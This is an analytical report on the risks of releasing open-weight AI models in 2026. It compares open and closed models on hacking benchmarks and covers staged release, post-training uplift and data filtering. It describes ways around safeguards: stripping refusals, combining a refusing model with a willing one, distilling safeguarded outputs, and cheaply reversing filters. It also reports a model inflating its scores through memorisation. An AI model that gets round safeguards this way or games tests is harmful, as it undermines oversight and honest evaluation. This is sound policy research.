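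Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. "Material" is as vague as "substantially", because the company attached no number to it. The evidence is also harder to check than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines published no scores for dangerous capabilities. The model card compares Inkling with named rivals on general ability and on refusals. On FORTRESS, a test of adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, the highest of the open models listed, and the lowest scored 36.0%. This result is reassuring for businesses that use the model as released, but it is little help in judging the risk from attackers, who can remove the refusals.

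Comparing a model with other open models was also less reassuring in 2026 than a year earlier, because the best open models had become much more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the most capable models released four months before it.

### Why matching the public models wasn't enough

Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of several kinds of input, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had left these factors, among others, out of their comparison.

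A model that accepts images can be more useful to an attacker than a text-only model with the same score on written questions. OpenAI had pointed out that gpt-oss, which handles only text, was of limited use in lab work that depends on visual information. Inkling could process a photograph of a failed experiment, but Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 could already process images, and they scored slightly higher than Inkling on one of the visual tests in its model card. Inkling's combination of features seems to have been newer. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes it as the first open model of roughly its size and context window to take text, images and sound directly. Sound may matter more for fraud than for biology, so assessing "multimodality" as a whole could obscure quite different effects.

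Customisation matters because Thinking Machines designed Inkling to be retrained and runs a service called Tinker for that purpose. If one of two equally capable models is much easier to retrain, attackers could soon get more out of it. They could also use software written for honest customers, including several common tools that supported Inkling from its first day. Developers would miss this risk if they tested only the released version, or that version with only its refusals removed.

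The full model's hardware requirements probably supported the company's conclusion about it. Even compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 GB of memory, which means several expensive chips, so most amateurs would have to rent access. Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights, compared with the full model's 975 billion, so more people can run it themselves. If those people had no comparable small model before, Inkling-Small could add more risk than the full model despite being less capable.

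Comparing Inkling with other open models is less useful for assessing the risk of accidents, which also depends on how many new users Inkling attracts. For loss of control, Thinking Machines sensibly compared Inkling with the best public models, open or closed, and found it well below them.

### Staged access as an alternative to immediate release

Thinking Machines treats release as a series of stages. A developer can first give selected defenders access through its own servers, then open a monitored service to the public, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. The company says a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. Under this approach, withholding can be useful for a limited time even if the developer expects to publish the weights eventually.

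Tinker offers an intermediate stage in which customers can retrain a model without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines says this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and withdraw access. The company accepts that retraining allows more misuse than an ordinary chat service, though less than publishing the weights. Customers who mainly want to adapt a model lose less from withheld weights when they have such a service, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't send patient data to another company's servers.

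Inkling didn't go through all these stages in public. Outside testers had early access, but Thinking Machines released the weights on launch day, when the model also became available on Tinker. The company previewed Inkling-Small that day and held back its weights for about two more weeks to finish testing. It plans to publish more detailed rules, and says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage or what change in capability or accessibility should stop it.

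## Outside tests of the leading open models

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose the rival models and most of the tests for their own comparisons. During 2026, two government institutes and several research groups and security companies also tested the leading open models, mostly for hacking ability. Their results show that two models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

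### Equal at maths, far apart at hacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, examined GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai published its weights in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it was so good at hacking.

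| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025: advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: puzzles from hacking competitions | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
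| ExploitBench: turning a known flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 did as well as Mythos Preview on the tests in the first two rows, partly because those tests are too easy to separate the models. When all the models score above 90%, a better one has little room to score higher.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It awards points for 16 kinds of progress, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned just over a third as many points as Mythos Preview.

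CAISI wrote PortBench and has never published it, so the answers can't have ended up in anyone's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on it, 19 points more than GLM-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at software engineering than even the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Results can also differ within hacking. SecureWorld's *Alert* cited tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* to say that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. This is compatible with the ExploitBench scores, because finding a flaw and building an attack on it are different skills.

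*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into usable parts and combine these into a complete attack. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 may have been a reasonable substitute for Mythos Preview for people who only wanted to find bugs, including defenders who wanted to fix them, but it was a poor one for attackers who needed a finished exploit.

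### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed one with similar results and counted the months between their releases. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

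AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on long attacks against simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to compromise fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

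| Open model | Closest match on short tasks | Closest match on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older |

Both open models did worse on the long attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance dropped much more. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best closed model for hacking even when it came out, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look better than it was on this network.

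Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro is the best open model, and a company is deciding whether to release the weights of a new model that equals it on short tasks but gets much further when attacking a network. If the company runs only the short tasks, it will call the two models comparable and release one that lets attackers do something new.

AISI says its tests of long attacks are weaker evidence because they used only a few networks. The tests also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so good results may not carry over to a well-defended company.

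It is also unclear why GLM-5.2 stalled after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, general improvements alone could make a later model much better at hacking, and a developer that looked only for specialised hacking training would miss the improvement.

### What an attempt costs

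The open models were cheaper to use, especially DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In paired comparisons on short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

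An attacker with $85 can pay for one run with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each of those 71 runs had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time (1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 0.76). Extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and failed attempts on a live network may give the attacker away. But if two models have the same success rate per attempt, the cheaper one may be more useful to a criminal on a budget.

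These prices are only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. Companies set them to make money, and someone who runs an open model on their own chips pays for hardware and electricity instead.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

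ExploitBench awards points for partial progress, so these scores don't measure how often each model completed an attack. An unfinished exploit could help an expert who can finish it, but it is much less useful to a beginner.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. This was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.

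On 17 September, when the weights of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were public, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. The paper concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but that it can also help defenders. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

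Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits commercially if customers and governments think a free rival is dangerous. But the finding also suggests that Anthropic's lead over a free model had shrunk to a few months, which is awkward for its business.

Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test on the Firefox browser in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits from security fixes that users hadn't yet received.

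Irregular's work gives a reason to discount some bug-finding scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that it reviewed, the model had used its memory of the original code. That memory makes a planted change easy to spot but helps much less with a flaw that was always in the code. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so this may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

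In these tests, the open models' safeguards generally did little to stop a determined user from getting practical help with hacking, even before anyone altered the weights.

### How many months behind?

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with what is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index. In October 2025, it found that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it put the gap at four months and eight points. In October 2026, it used a separate index for hacking to estimate a gap of six to seven months, as Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

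| What the test measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
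| Long attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking overall (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI's results suggest that open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. They used different tests on different open models, so both could be right. But a developer could choose whichever estimate suited its decision.

The size of the gap also depends on the date it is counted from. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the best open model as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that day gives late March or April, close to when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would then give a gap of about four months, which would fit well with Anthropic's comparison. If Epoch AI instead counted back from GLM-5.3's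 launch, its estimate gives January or February, which would mean that GLM-5.3 was still well short of Mythos Preview.

Measurement errors can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller or larger than it is. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also warns that outside hosting companies may serve open models in a degraded form, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI didn't use the developers' own services to run the open models, and says its set-up probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

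CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured their abilities. This makes the models look more dangerous than the versions on sale, but it is the right comparison for a decision about weights, because anyone with the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

For dangers other than hacking, the outside evidence is limited. CAISI's biology test recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Anthropic ran simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, and its *Frontier Red Team* page reports that open models typically fall between the company's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones. A developer that wants to publish a model with strong biology skills can't use the hacking results to show that an equally capable one is already public.

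### How far the baseline moved in fifteen months

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) updates the comparison with tests on new simulated networks that AISI built with stronger security. One of them had real-time antivirus on every machine, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three of the networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

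AISI's result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very capable at cyberattacks without any retraining by outsiders, even though Moonshot had said it cut hacking data before publishing the weights, as Constantin reported. The cut may still have had some effect. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Mythos 5, on a general index, so its hacking may lag behind its other skills.

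The table shows how the best open models for hacking changed during 2026. Each match holds only for the kind of test given.

| Weights public | Open model | Closed model with similar hacking results |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on short tasks |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long attacks |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview (April 2026) at building exploits |
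| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 (June 2026), on three simulated networks |

In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. AISI's gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models in that period implies that the best open model was then about as good at hacking as a closed model from October 2024 to February 2025. By November 2026, the best open model was about as good as a closed model from June 2026. In 15 months, the open baseline therefore advanced by roughly 16 to 20 months of closed-model progress, including the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI ranks among the largest it has seen.

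Suppose a developer will publish a model only if it is no better at hacking than the best open model, and it has a model exactly as capable as Mythos 5. In August 2025, this rule forbids publication by a wide margin. It still forbids publication in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 is the best open model. In December 2026, the rule allows it, at least based on results from AISI's three networks.

Withholding the model in December no longer denies attackers much, but the people applying the rule never had to decide whether it was acceptable for anyone to have a model this good at hacking.

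The baseline has moved in sizeable steps, whereas the ratchet in the earlier arithmetic raised risk by 5% at a time. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one test, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in another about two weeks later. The second score is about 50% higher, though the two tests may have used different set-ups. Nobody knows how such a rise in scores translates into harm.

AISI's December results also suggest that open developers were following closed ones at a fairly steady distance, since the gap between their models broadly held while the level of both rose. If so, a stricter baseline at a company like Amazon or Thinking Machines would have done little to slow the rise unless Z.ai and Moonshot had adopted it too. Closed developers probably had more influence over the pace, even though they kept their weights private.

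A commentary on Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech* page goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a computer on their desk. Kimi K3.1 Pro is such a model, and its weights are now public, but it is far too large for an ordinary desktop computer. Most people would have to rent access, which isn't much of an obstacle if, as Faisal reports, a successful run on AISI's networks costs about $42.

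The commentary's argument is also weaker for models better than Mythos 5, which AISI notes is not Anthropic's most capable model. If open models stay several months behind, a company that withholds the weights of its best model gives defenders that much time to use it before attackers have an equivalent. But the company can't know in advance how long the gap will last. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By the end of September, Anthropic was reporting that similarly capable open models had arrived.

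## Experiments on adapting and combining released models

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by doing more post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of 14 August 2026: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Tests of GLM-5.2 as released had therefore missed much of what its base model could do after more training. A company that compares its own model with a public one on release day can likewise underestimate what either model could do after more training.

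### What Z.ai got out of the same base model

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores for the two models.

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0: hard computer tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: an older version | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| SWE-Marathon: long software projects | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |

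The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose sixfold in about two months. On the older version of the test, GLM-5.2 already solved most of the tasks, so the same training added only seven points. The two models would have seemed fairly similar on that test alone.

The model's knowledge seems to have changed much less than its abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 91.7% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with the 91.4% CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. This difference between knowledge and abilities probably matters for misuse, because long hacking tasks depend heavily on planning and tool use, which post-training can improve. A person trying to make a weapon may instead need facts that the base model never learned.

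Z.ai applied its post-training recipe for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, most modelled on real software work. In one, the model had to find out why a training system had slowed down, fix it and prove that the fix worked. Baseten adds that the model had the resources a human engineer would have, including computing clusters. AI agents built many of the tasks, and a separate agent graded the attempts. The model's skill at exploiting security flaws grew faster than Z.ai had expected.

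The base model that people downloaded in June clearly had room to improve, but Z.ai's practice tasks also taught it things, so not all of this ability was already in the weights. We can't tell from the scores which abilities the training uncovered and which it added.

They also don't show whether an outsider could have done the same. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and few outsiders could build so many realistic tasks. It's also unclear which model Z.ai started from. Z.ai says GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the company as fine-tuning GLM-5.2 itself. If Z.ai went back to the base model, someone who had only the finished GLM-5.2 would have started from a different model.

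Some of the obstacles are getting smaller. Z.ai's training software, slime, is open source, and AI agents are getting better at post-training other models. On PostTrainBench, which tests this ability, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8%, up from 31.7% for GLM-5.2. So far, though, outsiders seem to have compressed GLM-5.3 more often than they have fine-tuned it. Its Hugging Face page lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, not counting any that were never published.

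### Why equal scores can hide different potential

Two models can get the same score in different ways. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving any task on a test, while model B always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others. If each model gets one attempt per task, both score 5%. With 32 attempts per task, A would solve about 81% of the tasks (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81), but B would still solve only 5%.

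This matters because much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes successful behaviour more common. Training can reinforce A's occasional successes on every task, but B has no successes to reinforce on 95% of them. Z.ai averaged the results of three attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench 3.0, so GLM-5.2's score of 4.6% doesn't show whether it was more like A or B.

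Experiments support the general idea. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the more tasks a base model could solve over many attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two small open models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that Qwen improved far more with the same kind of training. Even before that training, Qwen was more likely to check its work and to go back when an approach failed. The training could only amplify behaviour that already appeared in successful attempts.

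The base model also influences which problems become solvable after post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined 18 training runs on two base models and found that independent runs from the same base model tended to fix the same problems, but that these problems differed between the two models. Two public models with equal scores could therefore improve on different problems, even with the same training.

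Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to this potential. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on common knowledge tests and their performance on open-ended tasks after post-training. Longer initial training on general text doesn't guarantee a more adaptable model either, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes cases in which it made a model harder to adapt.

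Post-training also has limits. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a large improvement on the base model can require exponentially many graded attempts. Large gains are sometimes practical, as GLM-5.3 shows, but the proof suggests that a misuser can't turn every weak model into a strong one just by training it for longer.

A developer could compare the withheld and public models more fairly by giving both many attempts at each task and then applying the same post-training to both. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for its study but not the rival open models. If the withheld model has more room to improve, withholding it denies misusers more than the scores suggest. Withholding achieves less if the public model has more room to improve, and the public model's developer may soon do the extra training anyway. If a company had withheld a model slightly better at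 hacking than GLM-5.2 in June, the public would have had a better one by the end of August.

### Using models together

The experiments so far improved each model separately. A misuser can also divide the work between models, so GovAI's conditions include whether having both gives any extra benefit.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired closed models that were capable but refused harmful requests with open models that were more willing but less capable. The models they used are now long out of date. One test was to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded no more than about 3% of the time alone but 43% of the time together, which was the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone, and the best closed partner raised this only to 31%.

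Success generally rose when either model in the pair improved, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow. They concluded that even a well-behaved model could have a large marginal risk, and advised developers to keep testing their models after release, because someone might combine them with any new model.

The result doesn't fully apply to two open models. Llama lacked Claude's skill, and Claude's refusals kept a misuser from using Claude alone. If A and B are both open and equally capable, a misuser can remove the refusals from either and has less reason to use the other. Combining them helps only if they are good at different things, as in the earlier example of the malware and the email. The experiment shows that testing models one at a time can miss a risk, but it doesn't show how often two similar open models would be more dangerous together.

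It also involved closed models, whose weights only the company had. Withholding weights doesn't prevent this kind of misuse if the company sells access to the model, though the company can still watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

### Using one model to train another

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, is a more lasting way to combine models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on the answers of a stronger, safeguarded model. This closed about 40% of the performance gap between the two on dangerous chemistry tasks, and training on answers from better models had a larger effect.

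A company that withholds its weights but sells access still lets some of the capability out through the model's answers, and can't recall it once it is in somebody else's open model. But about 60% of the gap remained in this experiment, so the weights were still worth protecting. The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the percentage could be quite different for today's models.

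Publishing the weights would also end any control the company had over who uses the model as a teacher for other models. Releasing it may add little if an equally good teacher is already public. But if the new model is better in even one field, other developers could use it to improve their own models in that field, including models that cost much less to run. A comparison of A and B on release day would leave out these later models.

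### Smaller models and added vision

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have 753 billion weights. People often compress such models by storing each weight less precisely, which saves memory but can make the model worse. Another way to use cheap hardware is to read most of the model from disk as needed, and noze describes software that runs GLM-5.2 this way on a machine with about 25 GB of memory.

Running the model on a home machine is slow, which is a serious problem for long tasks. GLM-5.3 produces roughly 75,000 tokens for each task in Z.ai's own coding benchmark. That takes about 14 minutes at 90 tokens a second, the speed reported for Z.ai's service, but would take almost 21 hours on a home machine, assuming one token a second. That speed might be enough for someone with a few questions about chemistry, but it would frustrate someone trying to attack a network that people are defending.

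A new small model can therefore matter more than a trick for running a big one. Soon after launching GLM-5.3, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model with 320 billion weights. It uses 18 billion of them for each token, while the full model uses 40 billion. Vultr, a hosting company, says Flash is better than GLM-5.2 and much cheaper to run. If Vultr is right, performance that needed 753 billion weights in June needed fewer than half as many by the end of the summer.

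Flash also accepts images, while GLM-5.3 handles only text. Someone could now give an open GLM model a photograph or a screenshot instead of describing it. But Flash has a different internal design from GLM-5.2, so Z.ai can't have made it simply by compressing the larger model and attaching an image-processing component. Flash therefore isn't evidence that outsiders can easily add vision to a published text model.

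For a company deciding whether to withhold a model, the useful comparison is with all public models and their derivatives. If A has a good small version that accepts images, a small version of B gives fewer people something new. If A exists only as a huge text model, B could reach new misusers even if it scores lower.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Since others can retrain whatever a company publishes, the company might try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge from the start by filtering the training data. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, whereas someone who wants to undo filtering has to teach the model the missing material.

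In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each. For some models, they first removed documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag documents and, in one version, a small AI classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. The stricter filter removed 8% of the documents from the main stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

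The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but no better than chance on one format of the biology questions. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after the main training. Retraining on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly broke the other safeguards.

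Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words or parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

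But an effective filter can still be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at predictions about viruses, and the effect again grew with model size. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

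| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Over ten times that of safeguards added later |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion weights | Ten times that of a leading method for erasing knowledge |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | Reversed for under $80 |

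Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues largely agree that computing power isn't the obstacle, since anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the difficult part. The harmless test material they used comes from a project that cost over $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Most data on viral proteins is already public, so a shortage of data would do much less to stop someone from reversing the filter.

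Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on how the filtering is done, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so the attempts are hard to compare. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic.

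All three studies in the table used small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In the other two studies, filtering worked better in larger models, and in the protein models it also became harder to reverse. But Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need much more thorough filters.

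### Is filtering worthwhile when an unfiltered model is public?

The obvious objection to filtering B is that a misuser will choose A instead if A is public, unfiltered and just as capable. Filtering may then make B slightly worse for honest biologists without protecting anyone.

That would be true if A and B were perfect substitutes. But if B reaches people who couldn't or wouldn't use A, a filter keeps B from giving them dangerous knowledge. Filtering also gives up much less than withholding the whole model, because everyone still gets the weights.

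Filtering could also become more useful with time, because A gradually falls behind newer models. If every leading developer filtered its later releases, misusers would have to choose between an old model with dangerous biology knowledge and a more capable new one without it. A single unfiltered release near the frontier would remove most of that benefit, so the argument for filtering is strongest before anyone has published an unfiltered equivalent.

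A harder problem is that a filtered model can still use information it wasn't trained on if someone supplies it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on dangerous biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining and supplied information together. A public unfiltered model makes the missing information easier to get, so B's filter probably protects less than it would if no such model were available.

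O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up the information doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is reasonable for simple facts but less convincing for a very capable model, which might help a beginner apply a document they couldn't have understood alone. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so they can't measure how much a filtered model would help in this way.

O'Brien and colleagues relied on a form of the substitution argument when they published both their filtered and unfiltered models, pointing out that these were weaker than other open models of the time. But they withheld the text that their filter had removed. Although much of it came from public web pages, having it in one place could have saved a misuser a lot of work.

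Filtering training data looks least promising for hacking, where the evidence of capable public models is strongest. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether a filter can remove skills so closely tied to useful ones, since the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to defend it. Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's networks. During post-training, GLM-5.3 became much better at exploiting flaws, and a filter on the base model's data wouldn't have covered that stage.

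Maiwald and colleagues mention another approach, in which the developer trains the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject is confined to a small, separate part of the weights. The developer can then publish a version without that part and offer the complete model only to trusted users, such as defenders. Like a filtered model, the published version would presumably be vulnerable to retraining. A 2026 study tested the approach only on models with up to 5 billion weights.

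## Usage data on later releases

Misusers might not switch between equally capable models as freely as the substitution argument requires. Nobody publishes reliable figures on which models misusers choose, but Hugging Face records how often people download each model and which models they build on. These records show what ordinary users do when a new model is released.

Download records count requests for a file, which may come from a student, a hospital, a fraudster or an automated program, so they don't measure misuse. The records are still relevant because a criminal who wants to run an open model needs much the same hardware and software as everyone else.

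### How researchers count users

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's own logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models still looked implausibly popular because some automated software tests keep downloading them. For many comparisons, the paper therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

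Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, instead traced which models were built from which others. They collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models and drew family trees from the tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. This method misses derivatives that were uploaded without the tag or kept private.

The most recent detailed study is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading language models. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 and had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million by March 2026. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

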